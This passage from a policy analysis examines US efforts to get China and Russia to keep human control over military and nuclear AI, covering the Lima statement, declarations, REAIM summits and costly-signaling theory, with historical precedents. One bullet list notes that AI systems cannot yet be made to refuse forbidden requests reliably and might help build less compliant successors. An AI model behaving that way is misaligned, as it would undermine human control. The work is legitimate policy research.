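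Washington then tried to extend the pledge. In 2023 Jake Sullivan, then national security advisor, suggested that nuclear powers could agree to keep "a human in the loop," according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. The administration hoped to make progress with Xi at a summit in Woodside, California, that November, but it did not even get formal talks, as Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* recounts. Biden's aides said only that Sullivan would keep discussing the subject with Wang Yi.

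On May 2, 2024, the State Department's Paul Dean said that Washington "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation" (Torode, *US official urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control*, 2024). In September, China declined to sign the Seoul text, which repeated the broad 2022 wording. On November 16, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024).

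China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the same commitment in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). A second ministry account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), added that both presidents wanted a prudent and responsible approach to military AI, which the American readout had also reported. Both governments have therefore published their own accounts of this understanding, unlike the Shenzhen one, though Brookings points out that it is not a formal agreement.

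### How far Washington caused the Chinese statement

Sullivan has inside knowledge of the negotiation, but he also has an interest in claiming success. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) wrote that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, that Beijing distrusted American proposals for reducing risk, and that agreeing would separate China from Russia, which had opposed similar language. When reporters asked him on the day of the meeting whether China's position had moved, he answered, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). An analysis by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, also refers to earlier reports that Washington had been pushing a reluctant China, and notes that Beijing put the commitment in the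 last sentence of its readout's main text.

This is good evidence that American diplomacy produced the sentence, but much weaker evidence that the 2022 declaration did. Russia heard the same declaration and the same appeal in May 2024 and did not respond. China had also negotiated privately on the point for a year, which Russia is not known to have done.

The declaration may have made China's agreement harder to get. Lawfare suggests that Washington had nothing new to concede because it had already bound itself. It also raises the possibility of reactive devaluation, the tendency to value a proposal less because an adversary made it. But the earlier pledge also made it harder for Beijing to argue that Washington wanted a rule only for China. The public record does not show which effect was stronger.

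Washington probably did not have to change Chinese nuclear policy either. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024) found that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all emphasized human oversight of nuclear decisions, though it was unclear how far they meant the same thing. In March 2024 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, called for weapon systems to remain under human control at all times, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. The Chinese Communist Party also has its own reasons to keep nuclear decisions away from machines.

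Xi may also have agreed because of the timing. Biden had two months left in office, and Trump had threatened heavy tariffs. An agreement that required no visible change in China's forces would have let Xi end the Biden years on good terms and show the next administration that China could be a reasonable partner. No public evidence confirms this motive.

The most likely explanation is that the United States persuaded China to say publicly what China already largely accepted, and succeeded partly by asking for less. The 2022 pledge covered actions that inform a nuclear decision, which would include some uses of AI in warning and analysis, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision itself. China had refused the broader wording in Seoul two months earlier, which supports this explanation. But China may also have preferred to agree with the United States as an equal, rather than join a text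 that US allies had helped to lead.

The statement has been somewhat useful as a reference point. Lonergan notes that the Chinese readout of the September 2026 summit echoes it. The American half of the commitment has also survived a change of president, although Sullivan said in Lima that he had no assurance it would. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. But the policy still suited Washington, so this doesn't show that the government would keep the promise if it preferred to break it.

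Nobody has shown that the Lima statement changed how either country runs its nuclear forces. Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk that anyone would give AI control of nuclear weapons. According to Baptista and Chen, Lora Saalman of SIPRI considers the statement an important point of agreement but sees signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

### Why Russia did not follow

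Russia had less reason to adopt the pledge. Doing so would have meant accepting part of the 2022 paper, which condemned Russia's war in Ukraine in its opening paragraph. An analyst quoted by GZERO Media thought Moscow might want to negotiate the issue with Washington as part of a wider set of security questions. In *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, Depp (2024) expected Russia to resist because it favors nuclear systems that blur the line of human control, which would fit Perimeter.

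Russia does not reject the principle entirely. In its comment on the UN's 2024 resolution on military AI, it called human control over weapons that use AI "an important constraint," according to the Arms Control Association. Moscow seems to object more to American wording and outside supervision than to the principle itself. Russia would be more likely to accept a future invitation if Washington put its criticism of the war in a separate document. Depp suggests raising the matter in the regular meetings of the five permanent Security Council members, where Russia would help write the text.

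### The 2023 Political Declaration

While it pursued the nuclear pledge, the United States also tried to set a wider standard by issuing a declaration on responsible military AI in February 2023. No other country publicly signed the first version, according to Depp. American diplomats then negotiated changes with other governments and relaunched it that November. Forty-five countries joined, but China did not, as Wang reported for the *South China Morning Post*. By March 2024, 54 countries had endorsed the declaration and sent officials to Washington to plan three working groups, according to Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Russia did not endorse it either.

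The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* contains ten measures. For example, states should review whether their military AI complies with international law, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, and train the people who operate it. They should test systems throughout their working lives and be able to shut down any that behave unexpectedly. Endorsers also promise to release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, which lets each state decide how much to reveal. None of the measures bans a weapon or requires a person to approve each attack.

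*USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023), by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, called the declaration's commitments among the weakest any state had proposed. That is a fair description of the limits on weapons, but the loose wording probably helped the United States find so many endorsers. Some of the measures, such as testing systems and being able to shut them down, would also prevent accidents if armies carried them out.

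The November version dropped the 2022 promise on nuclear weapons that the February version had included. Bonnie Jenkins, then an under secretary of state, said Washington had removed it so that it would not become "a stumbling block." Depp attributes the removal to states that thought a rule about nuclear weapons would make those weapons seem legitimate. Washington had to give up the most specific promise in the text to attract countries without nuclear weapons.

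Depp also argues that a declaration changes little if the only governments that sign it already agree with it. China responded with its own Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, according to Shoker and colleagues. Each power then had its own text, and neither could serve as a common reference point.

The declaration now appears dormant, although the Trump administration is not known to have withdrawn it. In February 2026, Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* referred to work "previously done" under it and described the United States as stepping back from leadership on the subject.

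### The REAIM summits

The Seoul text that China refused came from a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands started in 2023. Each of the three summits has produced a non-binding document, and Russia has endorsed none of them. The table follows RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), except the last count, which comes from the list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

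| Summit | Endorsers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 45 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Only 35 of the 85 countries at the A Coruña summit signed its joint declaration on military AI during the event, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), and others joined later. The declaration's 20 principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and thorough testing. Much of this resembled the Political Declaration that Washington had written three years earlier. Britain and France, the two allies that had shared the US nuclear pledge, signed the joint declaration, but the United States did not.

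The A Coruña text did not mention human control of nuclear weapons, so that issue cannot explain China's refusal to sign it in 2026. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that the head of the Chinese delegation, Li Chijiang, said weapons must always remain under human control and that China would not enter an AI arms race. Jin Liang, who covered the summit for the newspaper *Beijing Daily*, gave as reasons for not signing that "responsible use" was too vague and that the declaration could lock in Western advantages. He also said that China was catching up quickly and needed room to develop its own military AI, and an American official could have made a similar argument for keeping a lead.

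### What weakens the United States as a speaker

Foreign governments can compare an American declaration with the Pentagon's own rules. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not require a person to approve each attack, and senior officials can approve weapons that select and strike targets on their own. American officials can fairly reply that they publish their rules and that China reveals much less, but they cannot cite the directive to support a claim that a human always decides.

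The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives rivals another argument. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company sought assurances that the military would not use its AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that a California court had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

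The Pentagon can argue that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use a product. Refusing a contract term is also different from abandoning human control. But a Chinese diplomat could ask why Washington wants other countries to promise something it would not promise an American company. US officials would need an answer before they issued a new declaration, and the best answer would be a limit the government had set for itself.

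American votes at the UN have also changed with the president. In 2024 the United States supported the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons and on military AI. In 2025 it joined Russia in voting against the next resolution on each subject, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026). The paper attributes the shift on autonomous weapons partly to the change of administration. China abstained on the 2025 autonomous weapons resolution and did not oppose the one on military AI. The American role in weakening the Geneva text in November is consistent with the change in American votes.

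Xi raised the general problem in Lima when he told Biden that a country that "always says one thing but does another" damages its own image and undermines trust. The Lowy Institute read this partly as a warning to Trump, who had abandoned international agreements in his first term, and partly as frustration with Biden. Either way, Beijing had reason to doubt that one president's declaration would bind the next.

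### Risk reduction as containment

Chinese suspicion extends beyond hypocrisy to containment. Jin wrote that Washington uses the language of rules to contain its rivals and preserve its advantages. After Lima, China's Foreign Ministry warned the United States not to use national security as a "pretext" to constrain and contain other countries. The warning concerned trade and technology controls, not the nuclear statement. But the same administration was restricting China's access to chips while asking it to discuss AI risk, so Chinese officials could easily connect the two.

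Sullivan replied in Lima that the controls covered only a very small fraction of trade, in advanced chips and equipment with national security uses. He later argued that intense competition makes diplomacy about the risks more necessary, because both countries are moving quickly. In the same article he wrote that he had worked hard to keep the American lead in AI. That statement confirms that Washington gains when China falls behind, as does Trump's talk of winning at AI. In the Crawford and Sobel model, Beijing would take both as evidence that b, the gap between the two sides' interests, is large.

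China's proposals can look equally self-interested. Torode reports that in February 2024 China urged the largest nuclear powers to negotiate a treaty against using nuclear weapons first. The United States has never adopted a no-first-use policy, and its officials could call the proposal an attempt to weaken American protection of allies. The United States would answer Chinese suspicion better by asking only for restraints that apply equally to US forces and do not affect chips, research or commercial AI.

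### A weak draft and a strong one

The two drafts below are invented. The first resembles much official language on the subject.

> All militaries must use artificial intelligence responsibly, and humans must remain in control. The United States calls on China and Russia to join responsible nations in reducing the risk of accidents and escalation.

This statement promises nothing specific, so nobody could show that the United States had broken it. It also implies that China and Russia are irresponsible, which gives both an excuse to reject it. The second draft uses two measures that the United States has its own reasons to want.

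> Any nuclear-armed state could mistake an accident for an attack. In 1988 the crew of a US warship mistook an airliner for a hostile aircraft and killed 290 people. AI could cause similar mistakes and leave less time to correct them. From July 1, 2027, no US ship or aircraft will fire on another state's ship or aircraft in a peacetime encounter unless an officer has seen the evidence, is free to refuse, and approves the attack. This rule does not cover automatic defenses against missiles already in flight. US commanders will not treat an AI-generated warning as proof of a nuclear attack unless a separate source confirms it. By the same date, we will publish the order that puts these rules into effect. We will give 90 days' notice before withdrawing the rules. They do not restrict research, trade or civilian AI. Any nuclear-armed state may adopt them in its own words.

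The difference is clearest in the answers each draft gives to a skeptical foreign official.

| Question | Weak draft | Strong draft |
|---|---|---|
| What will US forces do? | Use AI "responsibly" | Wait for an officer's approval in defined encounters |
| When does the rule start? | No date | July 1, 2027 |
| What would count as a breach? | Nothing definite | An unapproved attack, a missing order, or withdrawal without notice |
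| What does Washington want from others? | Unclear, and could include limits on AI development | The same rules, in their own words |

Outsiders could check only part of the strong draft. They could see whether the Pentagon published the order on time. After a shooting at sea, they could demand the record of who approved it, although Washington might refuse or release a false one. They would have almost no way to check how US commanders treat warnings of a nuclear attack. The draft's sentence on those warnings is still worth including because it gives Beijing and Moscow precise words to accept, amend or reject.

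The reference to 1988 makes the draft harder to dismiss as propaganda, since governments rarely open such statements with their own fatal mistake. The draft also contains no accusations and binds American forces whether or not others follow. US diplomats could reduce the risk of reactive devaluation by first showing the text privately to Chinese and Russian officials and accepting changes that leave the duties intact. A Chinese version could replace "approves the attack" with "human control," a phrase Xi already uses, but only if it also kept the description of what the officer must do.

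Publicly describing who decides may also help after an accident. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* cites research suggesting that national security experts are less forgiving of errors by AI-directed systems than of human errors, partly because they want to punish a rival for delegating lethal decisions to a machine. A rival that believed an officer had been in charge might be less likely to retaliate for a mistake. But it might also conclude that the attack was deliberate, so Washington would still need a quick way to explain what had happened.

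The Pentagon would probably argue most about the exemption for missile defense. A small attack drone can be as dangerous as a missile, but it can also look like a surveillance drone. A broad exemption would leave little of the promise intact, but under a narrow one, a crew could come under attack while waiting for approval to fire. The Navy would need to test the wording in exercises before a president announced it, because one unapproved shot would give Beijing and Moscow a documented case of the US breaking its promise.

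## Taking unilateral steps that cost something

Even a carefully worded declaration leaves foreign officials guessing whether Washington means it. An action can be better evidence if a government that didn't mean it would be less willing to take it. International relations scholars call such an action a costly signal. Even a large sacrifice is not persuasive if insincere governments would make it as willingly as sincere ones.

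### How an act changes a rival's estimate

Suppose an analyst in Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that Washington is sincere about keeping a person in charge of some use of force. Washington then publishes a statement promising to do so. The analyst believes that 90% of sincere governments would publish it, but so would 80% of insincere ones. Out of 100 governments in Washington's position, 27 of the 30 sincere ones and 56 of the 70 insincere ones would publish. Only 27 of those 83 governments would be sincere, so the analyst's estimate rises only to about 33%.

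Now suppose Washington takes a step that 60% of sincere governments would take but only 10% of insincere ones. Then 18 of the 30 sincere governments and 7 of the 70 insincere ones would take it. Since 18 of those 25 are sincere, the estimated chance that Washington is sincere rises to 72%. In the assurance game, Beijing kept its own human check if it was at least 50% sure of Washington, so the step, unlike the statement, could change Beijing's decision.

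The numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic (Bayes' rule) shows why statements are still worth making. If Washington refused to publish a statement that nearly every government would publish, the estimate would fall to about 18%, so conspicuously withholding one does considerable harm even though making one does little good.

The estimate depends heavily on why the analyst thinks the government acted. If the analyst thinks 40% of insincere governments would take the same step, perhaps to save money, the estimate reaches only 39%. A second, equally informative step would raise the estimate from 72% to 94% only if the two steps were independent, and a government willing to bluff once would probably be willing to bluff again.

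Washington cannot know exactly how likely a Chinese analyst thinks it is that the United States is bluffing. *Decoding Intentions* (CSET, 2023) recommends discussing costly signals with rivals and including such signals in exercises. American participants in Track II dialogues could ask their Chinese counterparts which steps they would expect a bluffing United States to avoid. The Chinese participants would have some reason to name whatever would hurt American forces most, so the Americans would need to check their answers against what Chinese officers write for one another.

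### Four ways to pay

In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon described two kinds of costly signal, sunk costs and tying hands. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more by asking when a government incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on its later actions.

| | The government pays whatever it does later | The final bill depends on what it does later |
|---|---|---|
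| It pays now | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| It pays later | Installment cost | Tying hands |

A government ties its hands when it arranges to be penalized for breaking its word. Congress could write the strong draft's rule on officer approval in peacetime encounters into law and require the president to report any exception. The law would impose little burden while the Navy obeyed it, but a president who ignored it would face hearings and possibly lawsuits.

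CSET also counts public policy statements and votes in international bodies as tying hands, but these tie a government's hands only if somebody punishes it for going back on them, and American voters may not. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) cites experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking reassuring promises than for abandoning threats, or did not punish the broken promises at all. At least one survey experiment has found that a country's reputation can make its assurances credible. A statute is a safer commitment than a speech because members of Congress can act on it even if most voters don't care.

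If the statute copied the scope of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy, it would leave out systems such as Maven. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not the software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action.

A sunk cost is one that a government incurs immediately and cannot recover. If the Pentagon published its test standards for autonomous weapons, it could not take back what Chinese and Russian engineers learned from them. Building a test range would prove little, because a government that planned to automate everything would also want good tests. Publication persuades only if openness does more harm to a government with something to hide than to one without.

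Installment costs are incurred over time. In Quek's example, the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend the host country. Construction is a sunk cost, and guarding and maintaining the base are installments. In a military AI example, the Navy could finish building a class of armed drone boats and leave them in port, where satellites can count them. The installments would be the patrols the Navy gives up each month.

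Keeping the boats in port is a weak promise about the distant future, because Washington could send them to sea a week later. It would still give Beijing fresh evidence each month, which a single expensive gesture would not. A Chinese analyst might also suspect that the boats stayed in port because they didn't work. To rule that out, the Navy would have to demonstrate them first, which could alarm the people it wanted to reassure.

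A reducible cost is one that a government pays now and recovers by keeping its word. For example, the Navy could pay for the consoles, secure links and trained crews needed for people to approve a drone boat's fire, and leave out the equipment for firing without approval. It would get full use of this equipment and training if it kept people in charge, but automating the boats later would waste much of the money and require paying for a refit. CSET's own example is investment in AI models whose reasoning people can follow.

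In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of signal improved credibility when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low. Reducible costs are therefore attractive to a government with a limited budget for reassurance. However, the experiments are a weak guide to how the Chinese general staff would react, because its officers have studied American forces for years and it is their job to be suspicious.

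American officials also have to interpret Chinese and Russian steps. A statute would constrain Xi or Putin much less than it would an American president, because no Chinese or Russian court or legislature is likely to enforce it against them. American officials would learn more from physical steps, such as letting foreign officers watch an exercise or leaving a working system visibly in storage.

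### Restraint in a race for advanced AI

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the four signals to a much harder problem. It considers a United States with AI so capable that it could impose its will on any rival without suffering disastrous damage from retaliation. The paper calls this a decisive strategic advantage and does not assume it is possible. But if China or Russia expected the United States to gain one, and feared that Washington would use it to threaten their survival, either might attack first. Demonstrating restraint means showing that the United States would not use such an advantage that way.

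The model has two kinds of United States, restrained and aggressive, and a rival that cannot tell which it faces. The United States sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the United States gains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Suppose an aggressive United States would gain 10 by exploiting it. If it has already incurred a sunk cost of 12, it cannot recover that cost by holding back, so exploiting the advantage still leaves it 10 better off. If it instead faces a penalty of 12 only when it exploits the advantage, doing so would leave it 2 worse off, so it holds back.

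The arithmetic for the analyst in Beijing describes signals that reveal intentions. Tying hands can also work by setting a penalty large enough that even an insincere government would rather keep its commitment. A sincere and an insincere United States would both accept such a penalty to avoid being attacked, so the rival learns nothing about Washington's intentions but is safe anyway. A large enough penalty can therefore protect a government that cannot count on good faith.

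Patell and Guest give two reasons why this is difficult in practice. First, a penalty that looks enormous today might seem trivial to a state that AI had made far richer, and a dominant state would worry less about its reputation. Second, a government can change after it has sent the signal. In the model, the rival holds off only if the chance that a restrained United States turns aggressive is no greater than the rival's losses from war divided by its losses from domination. If the rival would lose 20 from war and 100 from domination, it will tolerate a risk of up to 20%. Americans elect a president every four years, so a Chinese planner could easily put the risk higher.

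Each of their practical suggestions is modest, and they expect any effect to come from combining them. The US government could appoint officials with records of restraint and write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave. The Pentagon could stop using a secrecy rule that lets it brief only a few members of Congress on its most sensitive weapons, at least for weapons developed with AI. Congress could insist that the president consult it before a first strike.

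Such a law would need careful drafting. A 2014 bill on war powers defined a significant conflict as a combat operation "involving members of the armed forces" and lasting more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might involve no troops and end within hours.

Patell and Guest also explore stronger measures, which they call speculative. The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country that would seize or destroy them if Washington broke its word. It could build weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks, or a mechanism that disables important American assets if the United States strikes first. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran worked similarly, since UN sanctions returned automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

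They raise serious objections to their own proposals:

- Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse forbidden requests reliably, and a compliant system might still help build a successor that isn't.
- Rivals would have to confirm that no secret AI systems existed, which could require intrusive tracking of American computing power.
- AI that seemed harmless could still help scientists invent a weapon.
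- A sufficiently powerful United States might take its chips back by force.
- Either side might deceive a weapon designed to fire only in response to an attack.
- New rules for AI-derived weapons could suggest that such weapons were close and speed up the race.
- Once Washington could bind itself convincingly, rivals might press it for unreasonable commitments.

They conclude that restraint is very hard to prove to a rival that is certain the United States will gain a decisive advantage and abuse it. But if the rival is unsure, the United States only has to reduce the rival's fear enough to make a preventive war unattractive.

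Most military AI is closer to the easier case. A navy that broke a rule on peacetime encounters would gain a few seconds in one confrontation, and congressional hearings or the loss of a useful agreement could plausibly outweigh that. But a change in government is as much a risk to a rule about drone boats as to one about superhuman AI.

### Biological weapons in 1969

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on November 25, 1969. He ordered the destruction of the American stockpile and limited research to defense. The sacrifice was small because his government saw little military use for weapons that act slowly and unpredictably, and it had nuclear weapons to deter attacks.

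The Soviet Union opposed a British proposal for a treaty banning biological weapons until 1971, when it agreed to negotiate the final text with the United States. The two governments removed the proposal's provisions for on-site verification and its ban on research. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own program at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the treaty. The program violated the treaty from the day the treaty took effect in 1975. It was the largest and most sophisticated any nation has undertaken and continued under Russia into at least the 1990s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

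Moscow therefore accepted an American concession and secretly did the opposite, but it is less clear that Nixon's decision gave Moscow an advantage. The United States had given up weapons it did not want, and a matching American arsenal would not necessarily have stopped the Soviet program. The more serious mistake was signing a treaty without any means of inspection, which left the United States little basis for knowing whether Moscow was keeping it.

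The signal may also have failed because another part of the US government contradicted it. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's history of the Soviet program suggests that American intelligence operatives spread false stories about a secret US program after 1969. Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon partly because they wrongly believed the Americans were making one too. It is uncertain how much this mattered, since the Soviets also wanted the weapons for their own reasons.

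The same mistake would be easy to make with AI. An intelligence agency might want China to believe that American drones are more autonomous than they are, while the president is trying to persuade China of the opposite. The White House would have to decide which it wanted China to believe before announcing anything.

### Nuclear withdrawals in 1991

Washington had much better results with short-range nuclear weapons. On September 27, 1991, President George H.W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons from Europe, about 1,700 warheads, and destroy them. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Bush invited the Soviet Union to do the same but did not make the cuts conditional on its agreement. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2012) describes how crews at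 all 11 US bases taxied their bombers away from the alert areas the next day, leaving no American bomber on alert for the first time in over 30 years.

Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev answered on October 5. His speech was already written when an American delegation arrived in Moscow to urge him to respond. He promised to eliminate all nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for short-range missiles, and to take 503 long-range missiles off alert. President Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended the promises for Russia in January 1992.

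Some of the Soviet response was for show. Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, notes that Soviet bombers were not normally on alert, so standing them down changed little, and that Moscow already planned to retire the submarines it offered to withdraw. Even so, the two countries together withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons, according to the American nuclear security organization NTI. The total US nuclear stockpile fell by about half between 1990 and 1994.

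Shared fear probably motivated the withdrawals more than Bush's sacrifice did. A failed coup against Gorbachev in August had raised doubts about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons, and several republics that held them were moving toward independence. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, find that Moscow's reasons for responding closely matched Washington's for acting. The American sacrifice was also smaller than it looked. The Senate had voted that same month against funding three of the nuclear missile programs Bush canceled, and NATO allies increasingly resisted new ground-launched weapons.

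Neither side could verify the other's withdrawals. They exchanged implementation reports, but the Russian ones became less and less informative until the exchange stopped. Some Russian officials have since denied that the promises still bind their country. The former US officials Koch interviewed still considered the initiative a success. They had been ready to make the American cuts alone and had not expected so much in return, so even incomplete Russian cuts were a gain.

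Koch doubts that anyone can repeat the unilateral cuts of 1991. In 2010 the US Senate insisted that future reductions in tactical weapons be negotiated and verifiable, and relations with Russia have become much worse since. Military AI has had no event like the August coup to prompt such steps. A serious accident might provide that prompt, and a government that already had a list of steps it was willing to take alone could then act within weeks, as Bush did.

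### Anti-satellite tests in 2022

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris and forcing the crew of the International Space Station to take shelter. On April 18, 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground. The pledge was unilateral and took effect at once.

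The United States gave up little by making the pledge. The US Navy had already shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite, and the pledge did not restrict developing or keeping anti-satellite missiles, or jamming or otherwise disabling satellites. The United States also depends heavily on satellites, so it had more to lose from debris than most countries.

More than 30 other governments eventually made the same promise. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to do so. China and Russia voted against. They complained that the pledge left American space weapons untouched, and preferred their own draft treaty on weapons in space, which the United States considered impossible to verify.

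Neither China nor Russia destroyed a satellite in a publicly reported test over the next two years. That is weak evidence that the pledge restrained them, because China had not created a large debris cloud since 2007 and Russia had just proved that its missile worked. Russia also seems to have pursued other weapons. In 2024 US officials said it was developing a nuclear device to attack satellites, and it vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, while China abstained.

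The pledge did create a rule whose violation everyone could see, since many countries track debris. A Chinese or Russian test would now attract more criticism than it would have in 2021. Outsiders could not see whether the US had broken a promise about the inner workings of a targeting program, which is a reason to start with acts they can observe, such as limiting where drone boats patrol or letting officers from other countries watch an exercise.

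### Osgood's plan of small steps

In 1962, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to arrange such steps. One side would announce a series of small concessions, explain their purpose, and carry each out on schedule. It would invite the rival to reciprocate but let the rival choose how. Osgood wanted the first steps to continue for a while even without a response, because a suspicious government needs time to see a pattern. Later, larger steps would continue only if the rival matched them. At every stage, the first side would keep enough force to defend itself.

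The best-known precedent came in June 1963, when President John F. Kennedy said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. By August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning such tests. The governments had been discussing a test ban for years and had recently survived the Cuban Missile Crisis, so Kennedy's step was probably one of several causes.

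The Atlantic Council's *Build Cooperation Cycles, Not Security Spirals* (2021) recommends a related approach to China and Russia, in which each working agreement becomes the basis for the next. Its own examples show how fragile such progress can be. Trump and Xi agreed on four high-level dialogues in 2017, but only one met the following year, and all four had effectively ended by 2019. Washington should therefore choose steps it can complete even if no talks take place.

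A plan for military AI might look like this.

| Date | US step | What would count as a match |
|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | Publish an order requiring an officer's approval before US ships and aircraft fire in peacetime encounters | A published order saying who approves fire |
| January 2028 | Let Chinese and Russian officers watch a US crew reject a false target recommendation in an exercise | An invitation to a similar exercise |
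| July 2028, only after a match | Keep one class of armed drone boats in port for six months | Keeping comparable craft in port |
| January 2029, only if the rival's craft also stayed in port | Extend the pause for a year and offer to make it a formal agreement | The same extension |

The last date falls in the month a new American president takes office, so Beijing might sensibly wait to see whether he or she renewed the pause before offering anything larger. Washington would also need to treat China and Russia separately, because a Russian refusal would not justify ending a pause in the Pacific that China had matched.

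Small steps help because the rival's response provides evidence of its sincerity before the stakes rise. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing is sincere, and that it would gain 10 points from a large step if Beijing were sincere and lose 5 points if not. Taking the large step immediately would lose Washington 0.5 points on average. But suppose Washington first takes a small step that 60% of sincere governments and 10% of insincere ones would match. If Beijing matches it, Washington's estimate rises to 72%, and the large step would now gain it 5.8 points on average.

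If Beijing were insincere but understood the plan, it would have a reason to match the small step so that Washington would take the large one. If half of insincere governments would do that, a match would raise Washington's estimate that Beijing is sincere to only 34%, and the large step would be barely worth taking. The small steps therefore have to be ones that an insincere government would dislike matching. A published order is easy to match dishonestly. It is harder to fake an exercise in which foreign officers watch a crew overrule its own software, though a determined government could stage one.

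### When a rival pockets the concession

Critics of unilateral restraint argue that a rival will accept the concession, offer nothing, and keep the advantage. The Soviet biological weapons program shows that this can happen even when the rival signs a treaty. Officers responsible for winning a war have good reason to object when a president proposes to field fewer or slower weapons in the hope that a rival will reciprocate.

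Yoder supports this worry with theory, arguing that states find it systematically harder to signal peaceful intentions than a willingness to fight. A hostile state that expects to grow stronger has a strong incentive to cooperate until it does. Americans faced this problem with China in the early 2000s, because a China that planned to challenge the United States later would still have cooperated while its economy was catching up. In AI, each country can see the other as the rising power, because Washington sees China closing the gap and Beijing fears that an American lead will suddenly widen.

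Honest governments also hesitate, because restraint toward one rival can leave them weaker against another. If the United States kept drone boats in port to reassure China, Russia would benefit without promising anything. China might not know what to conclude from the gesture, because the United States could give up drone boats it cared little about while pursuing an advantage in cyber operations that threatened China far more.

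The objection is strongest when a step removes something the United States would need early in a war and could not restore quickly. It is also strong when a rival can secretly do the opposite. Both problems apply to a unilateral promise not to use self-guiding drones.

The objection is much weaker when the United States benefits from the step even if nobody copies it. In 1991, for example, American officials wanted fewer battlefield nuclear weapons whatever Moscow did. The objection is also weak when commanders would notice in time that they needed to reverse the step and could do so within days. A rival that doesn't reciprocate gains little from a rule that binds US forces only in peacetime.

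A step the United States wants for its own sake can still be evidence of its intentions. Yoder points out that a credible signal has to require a sacrifice from a dishonest sender, but not necessarily from an honest one. Requiring an officer's approval is a small sacrifice for a government that already intends to have officers decide, but a large one for a government that plans to automate. The entries below are judgments about how some of the steps compare.

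| Step | Cost if Washington means to keep human control | Cost if Washington plans to automate | What a rival gains by pocketing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute requiring an officer's approval in peacetime encounters | Low: occasional delays | High: must repeal or break the law in public | Little: the rule ends when war begins |
| Published test standards | Medium: rivals learn what US testers look for | Medium: much the same | Some help with its own testing |
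| Patrol boats built only for human approval | Medium: more crew and secure links | High: a refit and wasted equipment | An advantage if it can jam the links before a refit |
| Finished drone boats kept in port | High: fewer patrols | High: much the same | An advantage if war starts before the boats can sail |

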